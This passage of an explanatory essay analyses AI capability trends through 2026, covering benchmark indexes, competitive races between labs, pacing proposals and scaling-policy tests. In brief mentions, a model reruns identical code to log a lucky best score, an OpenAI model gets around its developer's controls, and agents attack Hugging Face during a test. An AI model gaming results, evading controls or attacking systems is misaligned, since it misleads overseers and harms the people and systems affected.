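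GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 fit this pattern, since neither large run put its developer clearly ahead. Neither model became known for a new kind of ability, either. On the ECI, Grok 4 was about a month behind the trend for leading models, which was an achievement for xAI because some of its earlier models had been almost a year behind.

### Eight months of progress in two?

Claude Mythos Preview was the next model widely described as a leap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. When outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Its judgment was still weak in places. In one session, it ran about 160 extra experiments, many of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement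 that it could record as a new best.

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then drew one straight line through the earlier Anthropic models that had set a new company record and another through the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began.

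The claim that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months uses the highest ratio between the new and old slopes. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, and two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. The table compares this with three other ways of reading Anthropic's figures.

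| Method | Progress | Time taken | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio from Opus 4.6 | 8.6 months | 2 months | 6.6 |
| Slope ratio from Opus 4.5 | 8.2 months | 4.4 months | 3.8 |
| Scores read from Anthropic's chart (about 153 to 161) | 6.1 months | 2 months | 4.1 |
| Height above the earlier trend (5.8 points at 13.6 a year) | – | – | 5.1 |

The four results agree more closely than the ratios do. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview arrived about four to seven months early. The headline ratio is high partly because the interval is only two months. That interval partly reflects Anthropic's release schedule, since the company was using an early version internally by February 24, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6.

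The size of the jump is also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. When most benchmarks are too easy for a model, adding or dropping a few can change its score a lot. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview were large. It also warned that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

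### Three explanations for the jump

Larger pretraining is the simplest explanation, since Mythos Preview apparently belongs to a new tier above Opus. Adding a larger tier gives a company a one-time gain, after which its models should improve at the previous rate.

Later models offer some support. Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, it also did unusually well on a test of factual knowledge where accuracy rises with size among models whose parameters are public. But prices and knowledge tests are indirect evidence. Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos Preview is also close to the industry's long-run trend, so if scale caused the jump, Anthropic was probably catching up with that trend.

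Anthropic credits its human researchers, who told the company that AI models had given them little help. The claim is hard to check, and it doesn't rule out scale as a cause, because a research advance may have made a larger model practical.

If AI had sped up the research, the pace might keep rising. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because testing ideas also takes computing power for large experiments. It thought doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain.

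If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt estimated a factor of 1.75 for the same gain. Mythos Preview could not have caused its own jump, so any help from AI had to come from earlier, weaker models.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and found it only 1.0 point above the earlier trend, within the margin of error. This result is consistent with a one-time gain from a larger tier. It provides little evidence about whether research has sped up, because nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to contribute much to another model. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 on output from Mythos Preview, in which case the larger model helped keep the smaller one on trend.

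Evidence from September suggests that the faster pace of 67 points a year didn't last. At that pace, the score of Anthropic's best model would have risen 27 points, from about 161 to 188, by September 1, when the company released Fable 5.1. On Epoch AI's public index, Fable 5.1 almost certainly scored below GPT-6 Astra's 169. That index isn't directly comparable with the one used for the projection, but a difference in scale is unlikely to account for 19 points. A smaller acceleration, to 29 points a year, would have given about 173, which is too close to 169 to rule out.

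### GPT-6 Astra on individual tests

Different tests of GPT-6 Astra can support opposite conclusions. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, using scores published by OpenAI. The last column gives the rise in the *odds* of success, which are successes divided by failures.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Attacks using recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 times |
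| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8 times |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6 times |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3 times |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 times |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 times |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 times |

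The gains are easier to compare as odds. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a given rise in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting score. A rise from 5.5 to 39 percent multiplies the odds by about eleven, as does a rise from 90 to 99 percent, so both represent the same gain in ability. The ExploitBench result looks dramatic partly because Sol started near the steep part of the curve, but an elevenfold rise in the odds is still large. Astra clearly improved much more at some kinds of work than at others.

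OpenAI built this version of ExploitBench from flaws that became known in the previous three months, because models might have seen older ones in training. On the original ExploitBench, Sol scored 78.5 percent and Astra scored 100 percent. Both scored far lower on the recent flaws, which suggests that having seen the older flaws helped them, though the new test may be harder. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Mythos Preview had already done this kind of work in April, so Astra extended an existing capability.

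The same is true of mathematics. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the best earlier bound of 240. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos had already solved open problems.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reported scores of 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. It ran Astra with its own *harness* (the software that passes information between the model and the test), which changed two settings. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. This score is fairer for comparing models and is still more than twice Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from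 how OpenAI ran the model, not from scale or any other change in training.

### Astra on the overall trend

Epoch AI initially gave Astra an ECI score of 167. A simple projection starts from one of the first two record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini at 136.6 or o1 at 142.7, and adds 14 points a year, which gives an expected record of 164 to 167 in September 2026. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, yet its score was at most about two months ahead of this trend.

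A result on trend shows only that larger runs and better methods together had about as large an effect as usual. Scale may still have contributed a lot, because the trend already includes the larger runs and better methods that developers keep adding, and progress might have stalled without them.

The index can also hide a jump in one area by averaging it with modest gains in others. An independent analysis that split the ECI into four kinds of ability found models ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind human experts at solving unfamiliar problems. A straight line doesn't prove that ability grows steadily, because a different statistical model could stretch or compress the distance between scores.

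How models compare also depends on the choice of tests. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. After Artificial Analysis updated the index that month, the two models had the same score. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Astra reached that score with 27,000 output tokens per task, about a third of what Fable 5.1 needed, an improvement that the index score doesn't measure.

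### The revised index and the newest models

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the purpose was to estimate uncertainty better and compare models directly. A Bayesian method calculates how probable each possible level of ability is, given the test results, and can therefore also calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another.

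Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. Astra now scores 169. There is a 72 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore well established, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance in the tests.

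Even after the revision, a score of exactly 100 percent would imply unlimited ability under the S-shaped curve, so the software has to replace it with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice of replacement affects the results. A score of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, while 99.9 percent means 999 to 1, so a small difference in the replacement could change the estimated ability. As models get perfect scores on more tests, this choice matters more at the top of the scale.

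Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on November 9. The same projection from o1-mini and o1 gives 167 to 169 for that date, so the model was about four to six months ahead. The lead may be smaller, since the revision apparently raised Astra's score by 2 points and may have raised Fable 5.2's too. In March, traders on the forecasting site Manifold had considered 170 to 175 the likeliest range for the year's highest score, at 29 percent, according to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*

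Faster research more plausibly explains Fable 5.2 than Mythos Preview. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But the estimate concerns an internal model newer than Fable 5.2, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

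High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What a clean comparison would need

OpenAI changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment training between Sol and Astra. It also gave Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search earlier text during long coding sessions. OpenAI publishes each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so the models may have used different amounts of computation per answer. Scores for the same model on the same test can also differ between sources. OpenAI reports 64.6 percent for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos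 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 68.1 percent.

To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would need to train a small and a large model on the same data mixture, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test them on the same harness with the same output limit. The developer would also need test questions that neither model could have seen in training. Ideally, it would train each model several times, because chance affects which skills a model learns.

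The developer could then vary one other thing at a time. Harnesses are the easiest to vary because changing them requires no new training, and comparing Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores comes close to such an experiment. The developer could compare reinforcement learning methods by applying each to the same pretrained model. Comparing old and new data at full scale would take the most compute because it requires a second pretraining run as large as the first.

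A less expensive version would follow the GPT-3 paper, which reported benchmark scores for smaller models beside the large model's. A developer could put a few of the small models from its forecasting series through the final reinforcement learning stage and publish their scores in the same way. OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include scores for such a series.

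## How do rivals respond when one developer moves ahead?

When a rival releases a much stronger model, a developer usually can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. It still has to decide quickly whether to rush out its own model, buy more chips, look for a cheaper method or keep to its plans. Rivals have moved faster since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, than they did after GPT-3, but many apparent responses came from projects already under way.

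Comparing the time between two announcements with the time the second developer's work must have taken helps distinguish a response from a coincidence. The times in the table are rough.

| Response | Time it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change prices or access | Days | OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, 2026 |
| Release a model that already exists | Weeks to months | Google's Bard, February 2023 |
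| Train an existing base model further | Weeks to months | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| Pretrain and release a new base model | Six months to a year or more | Google's Gemini, December 2023 |
| Build a large data center | One to two years, or four months at the fastest | xAI's Colossus, September 2024 |

### Two code reds

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and moved staff to AI products. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot, Bard, which ran on LaMDA, a model Google had first shown in 2021. Google had therefore rushed the product without changing the model much. A stronger model, Gemini, took longer. Google merged its two rival research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined laboratory announced Gemini that December, a year after the code red.

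OpenAI had its own code red three years later. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman told staff in a memo to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising and other projects. GPT-5.2 appeared on December 11. AI Central's *A week of new models* reports that OpenAI built every 5.x model before GPT-5.5 by further training the same base model, so GPT-5.2 needed no new pretraining. Most of the remaining work must also have been done before the memo, which could at most have hurried the last steps.

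### Buying scale, or doing without it

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. The company had no older model it could release quickly, so it bought chips. It opened its Colossus supercomputer in September 2024. By July 2025, when it released Grok 4, money and speed had brought it close to the leading developers, though not clearly ahead of them.

The spending plans of 2026 are harder to connect to any one rival's model. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But companies had decided a year or two earlier on most of the sites that opened in 2026. Renting is quicker than building. xAI had built Colossus 1 to catch up with companies like Anthropic, and Anthropic then leased it to get capacity at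 short notice.

American export controls limited the Chinese developer DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, so it looked for ways to use less compute. It disclosed that V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and V3 was the better model. This was less extraordinary than many people thought at the time, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, matching GPT-4 should have taken about a seventh of its compute by then. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

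In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, its first leading model trained mainly on Chinese chips. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central. The day before the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused foreign organizations of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. If he is right, part of a follower's saving comes from the leader's earlier spending, and the follower could not have reached the same point first for the same price.

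### Releases a few weeks apart

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining GPT-5.5 by March, so it started the project well before Anthropic's announcement. It could have chosen the release date in response to Mythos Preview, but it didn't compete on price, charging twice as much per token as it had for GPT-5.4.

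OpenAI's decision about access was a clearer response. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about forty partners because the model was good at attacking software. On April 21 Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Ten days later, OpenAI adopted the same approach and restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected security specialists (Jordamøn, 2026, *The AI Landscape*). A company can copy a release policy in days because it doesn't have to train a new model.

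The releases around GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 was not a response to the launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after Astra, on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon 27 days after Astra, on September 30. Those intervals are long enough to bring a launch forward or finish some post-training, but far too short to pretrain a large model. Outsiders can't say more without knowing when Anthropic and Google started those training runs.

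A price cut can be mistaken for a response to a rival. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes OpenAI as answering Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of its mid-tier model, but the article also says OpenAI released the cheaper model on October 26, two days before Google announced Carbon. OpenAI may have expected Carbon, but it can't have been reacting to Carbon's ranking. Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with 59 points until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it within two weeks with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

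### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

| Comparison on the ECI | Lag or lead |
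|---|---|
| GPT-4 until a better model appeared | about 12 months |
| o1 until a better model appeared | just over 3 months |
| Median stay at the top since February 2024 | about 7 weeks |
| Best open-weight models behind the frontier, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

The seven-week figure overstates how quickly rivals respond. It tracks models rather than companies, so it includes cases where a developer replaced its own leading model. Epoch AI lists o1-mini and o1 as successive record holders, and later o3 and o3-pro, all from OpenAI. Some lead changes are also uncertain because the gaps in score are small. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record rises by only about 2 points in seven weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 with 144.6 points against 142.7, but the 90 percent intervals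 for the two scores overlap.

Secrecy hides part of a leader's lead, as it did with GPT-3. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally six weeks before it announced the model. Rankings of released models become a less reliable guide to who is ahead as developers hold models back more often.

*Open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, show how soon an ability becomes available to people outside the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that they trail the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, although 8 points would take nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Faster progress at the frontier in 2026, or a difference in how Epoch AI calculated the two averages, could explain the mismatch. Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have never been less than four months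 behind.

### Does a lead in compute shrink?

A developer might expect to keep its rivals at a distance by spending more on compute every year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this works for a while and then stops working. They compare a developer whose spending grows every year with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. They use a scaling law for the best possible loss at a given compute *C*:

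loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap in loss after *t* years is

gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

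| Years since the budgets were equal | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. After that, the leader's loss is so close to the floor of 1.7 that extra spending hardly helps, while the meek developer still has room to improve. Under the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the gap would keep growing for about ten years. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the gap also narrows between rivals much closer together, because a tenfold lead in compute gives less advantage as both models grow.

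Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for the argument. On a hard set of exam questions, the gap between the best models overall and the best ones costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly. But prices also fall when developers find better ways to run models, and any two models' scores converge as both approach the maximum. When the researchers instead used models of a fixed size, as a stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap appeared constant or growing. They called these data inconclusive.

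If a leader keeps its algorithms secret, the gap becomes larger, but it still closes eventually as long as the meek developer keeps improving. In the formula, a permanently faster rate of algorithmic progress has the same effect as faster growth in spending.

Gundlach and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. Their analysis assumes that both developers' models learn to predict the same human text, but reinforcement learning and model-written text can teach skills that human text doesn't contain. Arithmetic affects only a few tokens in an ordinary document, so a model can learn it with little change in its average loss. A slight advantage can also decide who wins a contest, and here they cite Andy Jones's work on board games. Computer security is such a contest, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

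OpenAI has since published figures that support this objection. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's loss, or its equivalent *perplexity*, is the best single measure of progress. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. A difference of about 0.2 on OpenAI's text therefore separates a 2022 chatbot from models that can find unknown flaws in software. The table uses different text, but a gap of a few hundredths may still matter a great deal.

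The short lags of 2026 aren't proof of diminishing returns to scale, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have compute budgets of roughly the same size and publish or leak many of their methods, so the lags would probably be short even if returns weren't diminishing.

### A model of a race

Rivals that are close together may be tempted to save time on precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how far this would go if only one team could win. The model later appeared in the journal AI & Society, as *Racing to the precipice* (2016). It has a few simple rules:

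- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures *enmity*. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

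Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can finish first only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gains by cutting its precautions if

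*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ ÷ *e*

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ ÷ *e*, or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. This is the highest level of safety it can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with 0.4, while staying behind would be worth only 0.3. The runner-up would then overtake, and the less careful team would build the AI.

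| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, as does halving the enmity. More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five.

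The model's least expected result is that information about capabilities can increase the chance of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't tell when cutting precautions would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

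All these percentages follow from invented units and are not estimates of real risk. The model also leaves out much of what happens between AI developers. Its teams race once, to a single finish line, whereas the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times. Teams can't buy more capability, copy each other or share a safety method with a rival. They are all equally hostile to one another, and precautions can only slow them down. A reader of the forum post *AI arms race* objected that teams need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. A regulator would change the outcome, because a rule that binds every team would let the leader take precautions without being overtaken.

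### Who could afford to slow down in 2026?

For 2026, the formula predicts little caution, because leads are short. It also predicts that any developer that slows down will be at or near the front, and the main cases fit that. OpenAI had just released Astra when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index shortly before the company disclosed in October that it would delay its next pretraining run. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos from general release from February to June. Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

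A few cases can't confirm the race model, and OpenAI's pause has a simpler explanation. One of its AI models had gotten around the company's controls, so continuing would have endangered OpenAI's own systems. In the race model, neglecting safety harms a team only after it has won, but real developers can be harmed during the race, which gives them a reason for caution even when the race is close.

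The pressure in the model matches what many people building these systems describe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose control of the pace, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, in case those are needed, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

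Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12 and called for slower progress in the models' abilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

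1. Each company admits outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI, at least, had been considering a slowdown for longer than that. The day before, Altman had told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

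### What followed by December

On November 30 the companies made a second round of proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with a "speed limit" that would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, from using it to develop the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a British call for a global agreement to keep AI under human control.

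| Proposal | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for an international slowdown | July | The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | September | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI made the same commitment |
| Joint limits among companies | September | A voluntary accord at the White House, but no binding limit |
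| Thresholds based on perplexity | November | OpenAI published its scores but set no limit or date |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | November | Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own |

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The evaluators are the most concrete result. OpenAI's matching commitment is an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a precaution because job candidates and customers reward it. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also objects that a company must race for the lead to influence others this way, which encourages them to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

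Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that kind of information raises the danger. But companies can't agree on a threshold without a way to measure who has reached it. Perplexity is also a disputed measure. Microsoft's AI chief says that different laboratories' scores can't be compared directly, and Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

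Anthropic's pause is the largest voluntary delay in pretraining that any of these companies has announced. The company moved the start of its next run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The median stay at the top is seven weeks, which supports his view.

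The same six-week delay can lose a company much of its lead while hardly slowing the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the pause, as UA.News reports, and experiments already account for most of a developer's research compute. In Lifland's model, waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement in the models.

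Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one, and that its strongest products still came out on schedule. The delay is probably real, because the company had already told investors on October 26 about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs stronger evidence. This is why Amodei's plan starts with evaluators, and why he now says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

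David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the proposed law "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that smaller ones can't. His objection can't be dismissed for lack of a motive, since Anthropic would gain if the law held back new competitors. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to the few companies that train the largest models, though advocates of regulation point out that smaller models carry risks too.

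China is the harder problem for any American agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate. Amodei opposes a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal. If so, a six-month American delay would shorten the lead by less than six months. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American models, and DeepSeek's disclosures about its chips and parameter counts don't show how much they do.

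## What precautions do developers and laws tie to a step in scale?

Joint limits on the pace of AI are still mostly proposals, but some precautions already depend on a model's scale. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to test their models for dangerous abilities whenever compute grew by a set factor. Some abilities appear with little warning, so a developer that tests only the finished model may find one too late to prepare for it.

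### A test at every fourfold step

Anthropic (2023) set out the more detailed scheme in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modeled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model.

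Anthropic would test for the next level "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold "safety buffer" in effective compute.

Suppose a test first gives a warning at an effective compute of *T*, and the dangerous ability appears at 6*T*. In the worst case, a model is just below *T* at one test, and Anthropic doesn't test it again until it is almost at 4*T*. The second test gives the warning, and training can continue for about half as long again before the model reaches 6*T*. Without a test along the way, a tenfold scale-up would take the same model from just below *T* to almost 10*T*, well past 6*T*.

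If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them.

The scheme depends on the buffer being large enough. Snell and colleagues' earliest successful forecasts of an ability used models with about a quarter of the compute at which it appeared, so a reliable warning at a sixth of that compute would be hard to achieve. A partly trained model can also look weaker than it is because it hasn't had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so Anthropic planned to fine-tune models partway through training.

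OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later and set a shorter interval between tests. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi quotes the company's promise to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". A tenfold scale-up would therefore include three tests before the end, at two, four and eight times the starting effective compute, compared with one under Anthropic's rule.

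If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. At that pace it quadruples about every six months and doubles about every three months, so OpenAI had promised a demanding schedule.

### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic relaxed its scheme in October 2024. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had made its teams test often but less thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because it had concluded that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

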